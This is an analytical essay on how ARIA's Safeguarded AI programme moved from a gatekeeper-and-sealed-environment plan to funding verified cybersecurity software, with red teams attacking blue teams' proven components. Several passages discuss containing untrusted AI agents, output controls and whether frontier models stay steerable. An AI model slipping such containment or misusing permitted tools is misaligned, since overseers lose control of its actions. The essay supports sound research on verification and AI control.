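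The programme's own diplomacy had been modest. In August 2024, Dalrymple added plans for joint workshops, research visits and working groups, particularly with countries exempt from ATAS, the British vetting scheme for foreign researchers in sensitive subjects. These countries include the United States but not China. The plans suited a research agency, but they could hardly have produced an agreement between the United States and China, the two most important rivals.

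Dalrymple had already promised in 2024 to build up "large-scale civilisational resilience", and his examples in the podcast already included verified software. Ammann gave up the agreement that would have given defenders time to build that resilience, so they now have to work while developers keep racing.

This also changes what it means for a part of the programme to be the bottleneck. An agreement required every part to succeed and then developers to respond, whereas a verified firewall protects whoever installs it, even if nobody certifies a power grid. Each part's value therefore depends less on whether the others succeed. A weakness of the new goal is that attackers can choose their targets, so securing a tenth of a country's systems might prevent much less than a tenth of the damage.

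### An unchanged conviction and a new vision

ARIA said in November 2025 that its "conviction in the vision" was unchanged. That was before the statements on open availability and consensus, but ARIA still has the sentence on its programme page. The two theses differ a good deal:

| | Original thesis | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Formal models, specifications and certificates, with a small trusted checker | The same |
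| What the proofs are about | AI systems that act on the physical world | Also the code, chips and scientific models that AI produces |
| Role of the most capable AI | Works inside a sealed environment | Works in fleets of agents that use the toolkit |
| Route to safety | Developers hold back while society builds defences | Society builds defences faster, without an agreement |
| Influence on developers | Scientific consensus makes cooperation rational | Working examples gradually change what people attempt |

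The claim is true of the method but not the strategy. Ammann is more open about this in version 2.0, which she says sets out "the new programme vision". She uses the word "gatekeeper" only for the earlier plan, although her design, with its main controller, monitor and backup controller, is much the same. Version 2.0 no longer includes the game theory or the references to rogue AI.

The biggest loss is Dalrymple's sealed environment, which was meant to get useful work out of AI that nobody could trust or safely talk to. Ammann doesn't want to trust AI agents blindly either, but she lists as an open question whether to assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". Version 2.0 has no equivalent of the sealed environment in case they don't.

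### From Dalrymple to Ammann

ARIA presents the change of director as part of its design. Directors serve limited terms, which it says forces them to cut projects that aren't working and put more into promising ones. Dalrymple had led the programme for almost three years when, according to ARIA's programme page, he decided to become technical advisor. Neither he nor Ammann gives a personal reason in ARIA's written announcements, though they also discussed the programme's progress and ambitions in a recorded conversation with ARIA's chief executive.

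There is little sign of a break between them. When Nora Ammann left PIBBSS, the research organisation she directed, she wrote that she was joining the programme as technical specialist under Dalrymple. ARIA says she had "effectively been running" the programme alongside him, and she took part in the conversation that ended the machine learning award. When ARIA announced the handover, it treated the shift in applications as already under way.

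The new emphasis matches her interests. In *Nora Ammann*, a profile for the research training programme MATS, she describes her field as "AI assurance and civilisational resilience". But she was already director by then, so she may have been describing her job. The change of director is at most weak evidence of a change of mind.

### Sorting the revisions

Each revision could reflect a new belief about which part binds, who else will supply it, whether the original goal is within reach, or how much time is left. The last column is an interpretation, not something ARIA has said:

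| Date | Revision | ARIA's stated reason | Belief that probably changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Applications call moves up to second place | Feedback about "de-risking applicability" | Which part binds: adoption might |
| August 2024 | Machine learning may use estimates that are correct only in the limit | To include every approach of interest | Which part binds: proof search might |
| August 2024 | Sociotechnical work moves to scaffolding | It supports applications and suits several academic groups | None; a matter of organisation |
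| August 2024 | Plans for international cooperation | To realise the workflow's full potential | None; a step towards the original goal |
| November 2025 | No machine learning award | General models will soon have many of the capabilities "by default" | Who else will supply it |
| November 2025 | Tooling expands to software, hardware and other areas | The toolkit can become a foundation for the next generation of AI | How much time is left |
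| Early 2026 | Cybersecurity replaces the second cyber-physical phase | Dangerous AI is openly available, and the need is urgent | Whether the goal is within reach, and how much time is left |
| Spring 2026 | Ammann succeeds Dalrymple | His decision, within a system of limited terms | None |
| May 2026 | Resilience replaces the agreement | Timely consensus is less likely | Whether the goal is within reach |

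Doubts about a particular component explain only two of these revisions, both from 2024, and neither shifted much funding. The larger funding changes came later and followed from beliefs about other developers, the time left or the goal.

One sentence in version 2.0 looks like an exception. Ammann writes that the bottleneck is increasingly "not just raw AI capabilities" but whether people can direct them towards outcomes they can trust. This supports spending on tools, but she is describing what limits society's use of AI rather than comparing the parts of the programme. She also wrote it about six months after ARIA had decided to move the £18m. The sentence doesn't specify whether languages, software or human audits hold back trust the most.

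### Opportunity and urgency explain most of the later changes

ARIA stopped the machine learning award before deciding what to do instead. In the interview, Dalrymple was grateful that ARIA lets directors change course "before the picture is complete" and that he had time to develop the new vision. He had £18m to redirect and about two years left. He said he moved towards software because AI would transform society sooner than he had expected and people would need good tools for overseeing research by AI agents. He also cited the much quicker feedback in information technology, but did not say that power grids had proved too hard.

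An example with invented numbers shows how urgency alone can change a funder's choice. A certified grid controller is worth 100 and takes six years to deploy, a verified firewall is worth 40 and takes two, and neither has any value after a crisis caused by AI. The crisis is equally likely at any time, and the average wait for it is $m$ years. The expected values are then

$$100\,e^{-6/m}\quad\text{and}\quad 40\,e^{-2/m}$$

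If $m$ is ten, the grid controller is worth 55 and the firewall 33. If $m$ falls to three, the controller is worth 14 and the firewall 21, so the funder should switch to the firewall even though the controller is no harder to build than before.

ARIA also announced that Kathleen Fisher, who had led the American verified-software programme HACMS, would take over as its chief executive in February 2026. Dalrymple mentioned her work when he proposed the firewall in November. There is no evidence that she influenced the choice, and he had been interested in verified software before then. But such a programme is easier to start when the head of the agency has already run one.

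Urgency explains the extra £18m for tooling less well, because Ammann calls that work "long-horizon technical bets". She may expect AI to speed up the work. Or ARIA may have kept Dalrymple's 2024 view of the bottleneck through every revision, and still believe that most of the programme depends on the theory succeeding.

Ammann's plans for applications provide some support for this second explanation. She wants to move from software to hardware and then to energy or transport "as the underlying tooling and capabilities mature", which implies that the tools aren't yet ready for those systems. She is also considering another applications call in 2027. If she returned to power grids because the tools had improved, that would suggest the tools had been the obstacle, but if she still chose software after they improved, urgency would be the better explanation.

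## What the cybersecurity projects can and cannot show about the bottleneck

The cybersecurity projects should produce clearer evidence than the programme's earlier work, because an independent team will attack whatever they build. ARIA opened the £20m call on 20 May 2026, seeking three to six "blue teams" (defenders) to build software good enough for real use, with machine-checked proofs of its most important security properties. A single "red team" would try to break into each blue team's software.

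The work runs in eight-week sprints. A blue team spends six weeks building and verifying a component while the red team watches, with full access to the code and proofs. The red team then attacks the component for a week and writes a report. In the last week, the blue team studies the report and agrees on its next target with ARIA. The schedule, from September 2026 to the end of November 2027, allows at most eight sprints.

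Each blue team was to get £2.5m to £3.5m, mostly for two to four people and their computing. ARIA expected computing to cost up to £200,000 a sprint, or £1.6m over eight sprints, about half of a typical award. The red team was to get £2m to £3m.

ARIA judges the blue teams on how precise their specifications are, how well their components withstand attack, how much AI extended what the teams could do, and whether anyone is likely to install the result. Teams own their software but must publish the specifications and proofs. If a team has taken no steps towards real use a year after its project ends, ARIA may transfer the commercial rights or require the team to release the software openly.

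### What a proof about a login server covers

One of ARIA's six example targets is a verified SSH server, the program through which administrators log in to distant machines. A single bug in such a program can give an attacker full control of millions of computers. The attacker in this example has no account but can send the server any data at all. One property to prove is that nobody gets a session without logging in:

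$$\forall x\;\forall t:\quad \text{Session}(x,t)\;\Rightarrow\;\exists s\le t:\ \text{ValidLogin}(x,s)$$

Here $x$ is everything that arrives at the server. For every $x$, if a session is open at step $t$, the server must have accepted a valid login at or before step $t$.

Unlike the specification for the power grid, this one contains no probabilities. It covers every message that anyone could send, so nobody has to predict the attacker, and published standards define what a valid login is. This spares the teams most of the world-modelling, but every proof still leaves something out:

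| Example target | What the proof would establish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SSH server | Malformed messages do no damage, and only valid logins open sessions | Errors in the cryptography or the operating system |
| TLS server (TLS encrypts connections to websites) | Connections follow the standard, and attackers can't force weaker encryption | Faulty hardware, and secrets that leak through timing |
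| Control software for a private network | Only authorised devices can find and reach one another | Errors in the encrypted connection or in issuing identities |
| Output control for an AI system | Every output goes through all the required checks | Whether the checks recognise harmful output |
| Containment for AI agents | An agent can use only the tools, files and connections it has permission for | Whether it misuses them |
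| Proof checker | Every theorem it accepts follows from the axioms | Whether the theorem says what people meant |

The output control is the closest of these to Dalrymple's gatekeeper, but it is much weaker. The proof would show only that nothing bypassed the checks, not that an output is safe.

### Eight projects and no results yet

ARIA has since chosen eight projects, which share £22m. Its announcement doesn't include the teams' names or their exact targets. ARIA gives two examples of the work: containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices. It also mentions hardware, although the call was for software components. ARIA doesn't say whether the red team is one of the eight, and the average of £2.75m per project is consistent with either possibility.

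The announcement contains no results, which is unsurprising given the schedule. If the teams started on 1 September as planned, their first sprint would have ended in late October 2026. ARIA plans a workshop after the first three sprints, in mid-February 2027 at the earliest.

ARIA is also still accepting proposals for more blue teams, which it reviews every quarter. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice *ARIA*, the autumn round closes on 31 October and applicants will hear by 30 November. A team chosen then would have time for about five sprints.

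The red team may have too many projects to attack each one thoroughly. ARIA wrote its job description for three to five blue teams at a time, and there are now at least seven, unless some start later. Each attack lasts only a week. To use invented numbers, if attackers take six weeks on average to find a flaw, and are equally likely to find it at any moment, they have a 15% chance of finding it in one week and a 63% chance in six. The red team's six weeks of observation will improve these odds. But a component that survives one sprint has passed a fairly mild test, and evidence from successive attacks accumulates only if the blue team keeps building on the same component.

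### Why ARIA chose cybersecurity

ARIA's main reason is that AI is making attacks cheaper. It cites Claude Mythos Preview, which found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw would have let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it. The threat has grown since the call. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in The Straits Times, reported that governments and companies took websites offline on 22 October 2026 after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP.

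Defenders can use the same models to find and fix bugs. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, supports this but doesn't think it is enough. She argues that better bug-finding helps attackers and defenders about equally, and that defenders then have to install each fix on old systems they can't easily switch off. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once.

ARIA limits this argument to what it calls "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work entirely by sending data to a machine. The term excludes phishing, badly configured systems and tampering by suppliers. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would not prevent most of the damage.

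The other attraction is the fast feedback Dalrymple mentioned. A blue team learns within eight weeks whether skilled attackers can get past its proof, whereas blackouts are too rare to test a grid controller that quickly.

### The helicopter that attackers could not take over

ARIA also had a precedent in DARPA's HACMS programme. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots.

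Professional attackers first spent six weeks on the original vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They took control of the quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer. The researchers then gave the quadcopter about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They didn't prove that all of it was correct in every respect. They proved three properties of the whole system:

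- It is memory safe, which rules out many of the bugs that attackers exploit most.
- It ignores any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- It eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it.

The attackers got another six weeks, with the complete source code, and failed to break in.

In the next, harder test, the researchers used seL4, a formally verified microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system), to divide one of the quadcopter's computers into two parts. One part ran the critical software and the other ran ordinary Linux with an unverified camera application. The attackers had full control of the Linux part and six weeks to break out of it. They failed on both the quadcopter and the helicopter. When they attacked during one flight, they destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference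 in how it handled.

These are strong results, but Fisher ran HACMS, so the paper isn't an independent evaluation. It is also hard to tell how much the proofs contributed. The original quadcopter had no security, so ordinary credentials would have stopped some of the first attacks. The Linux test is more convincing because the attackers started inside the vehicle, but Fisher and colleagues report no comparison with an unverified microkernel. ARIA could make such a comparison by having a similar team build components with the same AI and budget but without proofs, and having its red team attack those too.

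### What the proofs cost in labour

The seL4 microkernel has about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of proof. Fisher and colleagues give two person-years for design and programming, 11 for the proof, and nine for improving the proof tools. ARIA gives a total of about 27. For CompCert, a verified compiler, Fisher and colleagues give three person-years and ARIA gives six. The two sources may be counting different versions or different parts of the work.

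Not counting the nine years spent on tools, the seL4 team completed fewer than 800 lines of verified code per person-year. At that rate, a blue team of four would verify about 350 lines in a sprint and fewer than 4,000 in the whole project. But seL4 was unusually laborious. Another group verified a 2,000-line hypervisor (software that lets several operating systems share a computer) in one person-year. At that rate, the blue team could verify 10,000 lines in the whole project.

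A full SSH or TLS server has tens of thousands of lines of code. If small teams deliver verified servers by late 2027, AI will have greatly reduced the labour that proof requires, whichever earlier estimate is the baseline.

### These projects test scale more than scope

In version 2.0 of the thesis, Ammann distinguishes extending the scope of formal methods from extending their scale. Scope is the range of systems that people can model and verify. It grows as they move from discrete to continuous states, from known probabilities to Knightian uncertainty, and from software to physical systems. Scale is how close the verified result comes to real use, from a toy example to a component that people maintain, update and defend against attackers.

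HACMS achieved impressive scale with fairly narrow scope. In its last phase, for example, the researchers gave the helicopter a geofence, a monitor that stops it from leaving a permitted area, and proved that the software was correct. To use invented numbers, suppose the helicopter flies at 20 metres per second and can slow down by 4 metres per second every second. It needs 50 metres to stop:

$$\frac{20^2}{2\times 4}=50$$

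The monitor starts braking 50 metres before the boundary. If a strong tailwind reduces the deceleration to 2.5 metres per second squared, the helicopter needs 80 metres to stop and overshoots the boundary by 30 metres. The proof is still valid because it covers only what the software does. Proving that the helicopter stays inside the area would require a model of its motion and the wind.

Most of the cybersecurity work is on the HACMS side of this line. ARIA says in the call that the tooling area should expand the kinds of systems that formal methods can handle, while the blue teams find out what is possible with tools that already exist or are on the way. Verifying an SSH server doesn't require modelling temperatures or storms, so it needs hardly any of the features that make the programme's modelling language hard to design.

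A few targets would widen the scope somewhat. An SSH server has to stay correct when several events interrupt one another in any order, which is harder to verify than a program that does one thing at a time. ARIA would also like proofs to extend down to the processor. Manufacturers usually describe a processor's instructions only in prose, over hundreds of pages, and two chips can implement the same ambiguous sentence differently, so somebody has to write a formal model before any proof can start. This is still far easier than modelling a power grid in a storm, because a processor has discrete states and a designer who can answer questions.

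### What each outcome would suggest

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists three barriers to verified software: a lack of suitable tools, the cost of using them, and the risk that nobody adopts the result. These correspond roughly to three of the rival views of the programme's bottleneck. The remaining view is that the hard part is deciding what to prove, and Ammann acknowledges in her letter that this matters here too.

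| Outcome | What it would suggest | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Teams verify large components with existing tools | Proof labour was the bottleneck for software, and general AI has eased it | Teams chose easy targets |
| Proofs stall | AI or the tools are still too weak | Teams spent the time on specifications |
| Proofs succeed, but attackers get in | Deciding what to prove is the bottleneck | Attackers used a route the team had openly excluded |
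| Components withstand attack, but nobody installs them | Adoption is the bottleneck | Customers had too little time, or the components were slow |
| Teams switch to the programme's own tools | Better tools were needed | Teams wanted to please their funder |

**Success with existing tools** looks the most likely of these. Ammann tells applicants to use "whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on", and cites a team that used a general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and prove that decompressing a file always recovers the original. *Proofs Promptly*, by Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues, also describes AI agents that wrote thousands of lines of machine-checked code with an existing proof assistant, though it calls this account anecdotal.

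Such a result would support Dalrymple's decision to stop the machine learning award, at least for proofs about software. It would not show that anybody needed the new modelling language, because the teams would have succeeded without it. It also would not be much evidence against the language, since the theorists designed it mainly for systems that these teams won't work on.

Teams choose a new target for each eight-week sprint, so a team in difficulty can pick something easier and still finish every sprint. The percentage of successful sprints therefore matters less than how fast the targets grow. ARIA could make progress easier to judge by publishing the size of each component, the hours and computing it took, and the targets that teams abandoned.

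A stall would be difficult to diagnose without those records. Fisher and colleagues discuss why the seL4 microkernel took so much more work than the CompCert compiler. A compiler is correct if the program it produces behaves as the original code says it should, but there is no similarly short definition of a correct microkernel. A compiler also works in separate stages, so its proof divides into separate parts, whereas the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on one another. If the blue teams succeed with compiler-like components and stall on kernel-like ones, stronger proof search alone may not be enough. They would need help with specifications, or better ways to divide a proof.

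A successful attack could exploit a flaw in the verified code, in code nobody verified, or in the model of the hardware. For example, researchers tested CompCert, a partly verified compiler, and other compilers on randomly generated programs. They found bugs in CompCert too, but only in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware, both of which the proof assumed were correct. After six years of processor time, they had found no case in which the verified part produced wrong code.

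If the red team gets in through a gap like that, or through a property the blue team forgot to specify, the break-in would support the view that deciding what to prove is the bottleneck. A bug in the proof checker would instead be a problem with the tools. A stolen password would be little evidence of either, because no team promised to prevent password theft.

Whether teams stop repeating their mistakes also matters more than the number of successful attacks. A blue team can correct a specification in the next sprint, and if its gaps become rare after three or four rounds, the problem is manageable for software. That result wouldn't carry over to power grids, because no red team can produce a rare storm to reveal what the engineers forgot.

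ARIA calls adoption the programme's "ultimate test of success", but it will be the slowest result to appear. The projects end a month before the programme does, and ARIA gives teams another year to take steps towards real use. Few customers will have replaced an important server by the end of 2027, however good the new one is.

HACMS gives some reason to worry, because it had succeeded by 2017, yet nine years later Ammann still calls formal methods "a specialist's instrument". She mainly blames the cost of proofs. Fisher and colleagues also named cost, along with slower software, later release dates and the fact that software companies rarely have to pay for the damage their bugs cause. The blue teams could help to separate these explanations. If AI makes proofs cheap and companies still don't want verified software, their cost wasn't the main obstacle.

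Slow software is probably the easiest of these problems to solve. Programs compiled with CompCert ran 12% slower than those from a standard compiler at a common setting. Fisher and colleagues explain that verified code isn't inherently slow. Programmers speed up software by adding special cases, and each one needs more proof, so researchers stop once the software is fast enough. They could make it faster if proofs took less work.

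The blue teams' choice of tools could be the most informative result for ARIA, but their first choices will reveal little. The teams began work a year before the programme's own software was due, so nearly all of them will have started with something else. Changing tools halfway through a project takes considerable effort, so a voluntary switch to the programme's software in 2027 would be good evidence that the new tools are better.

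Which tools they adopt would also matter. The programme's database for AI agents could be very useful to a team with 50,000 lines of code to verify, even if that team never writes a world model. Its success would support Ammann's bet on infrastructure, but the case for the modelling language would still depend on systems like the helicopter in the wind. The best evidence for either tool would be a company choosing it without ARIA funding.
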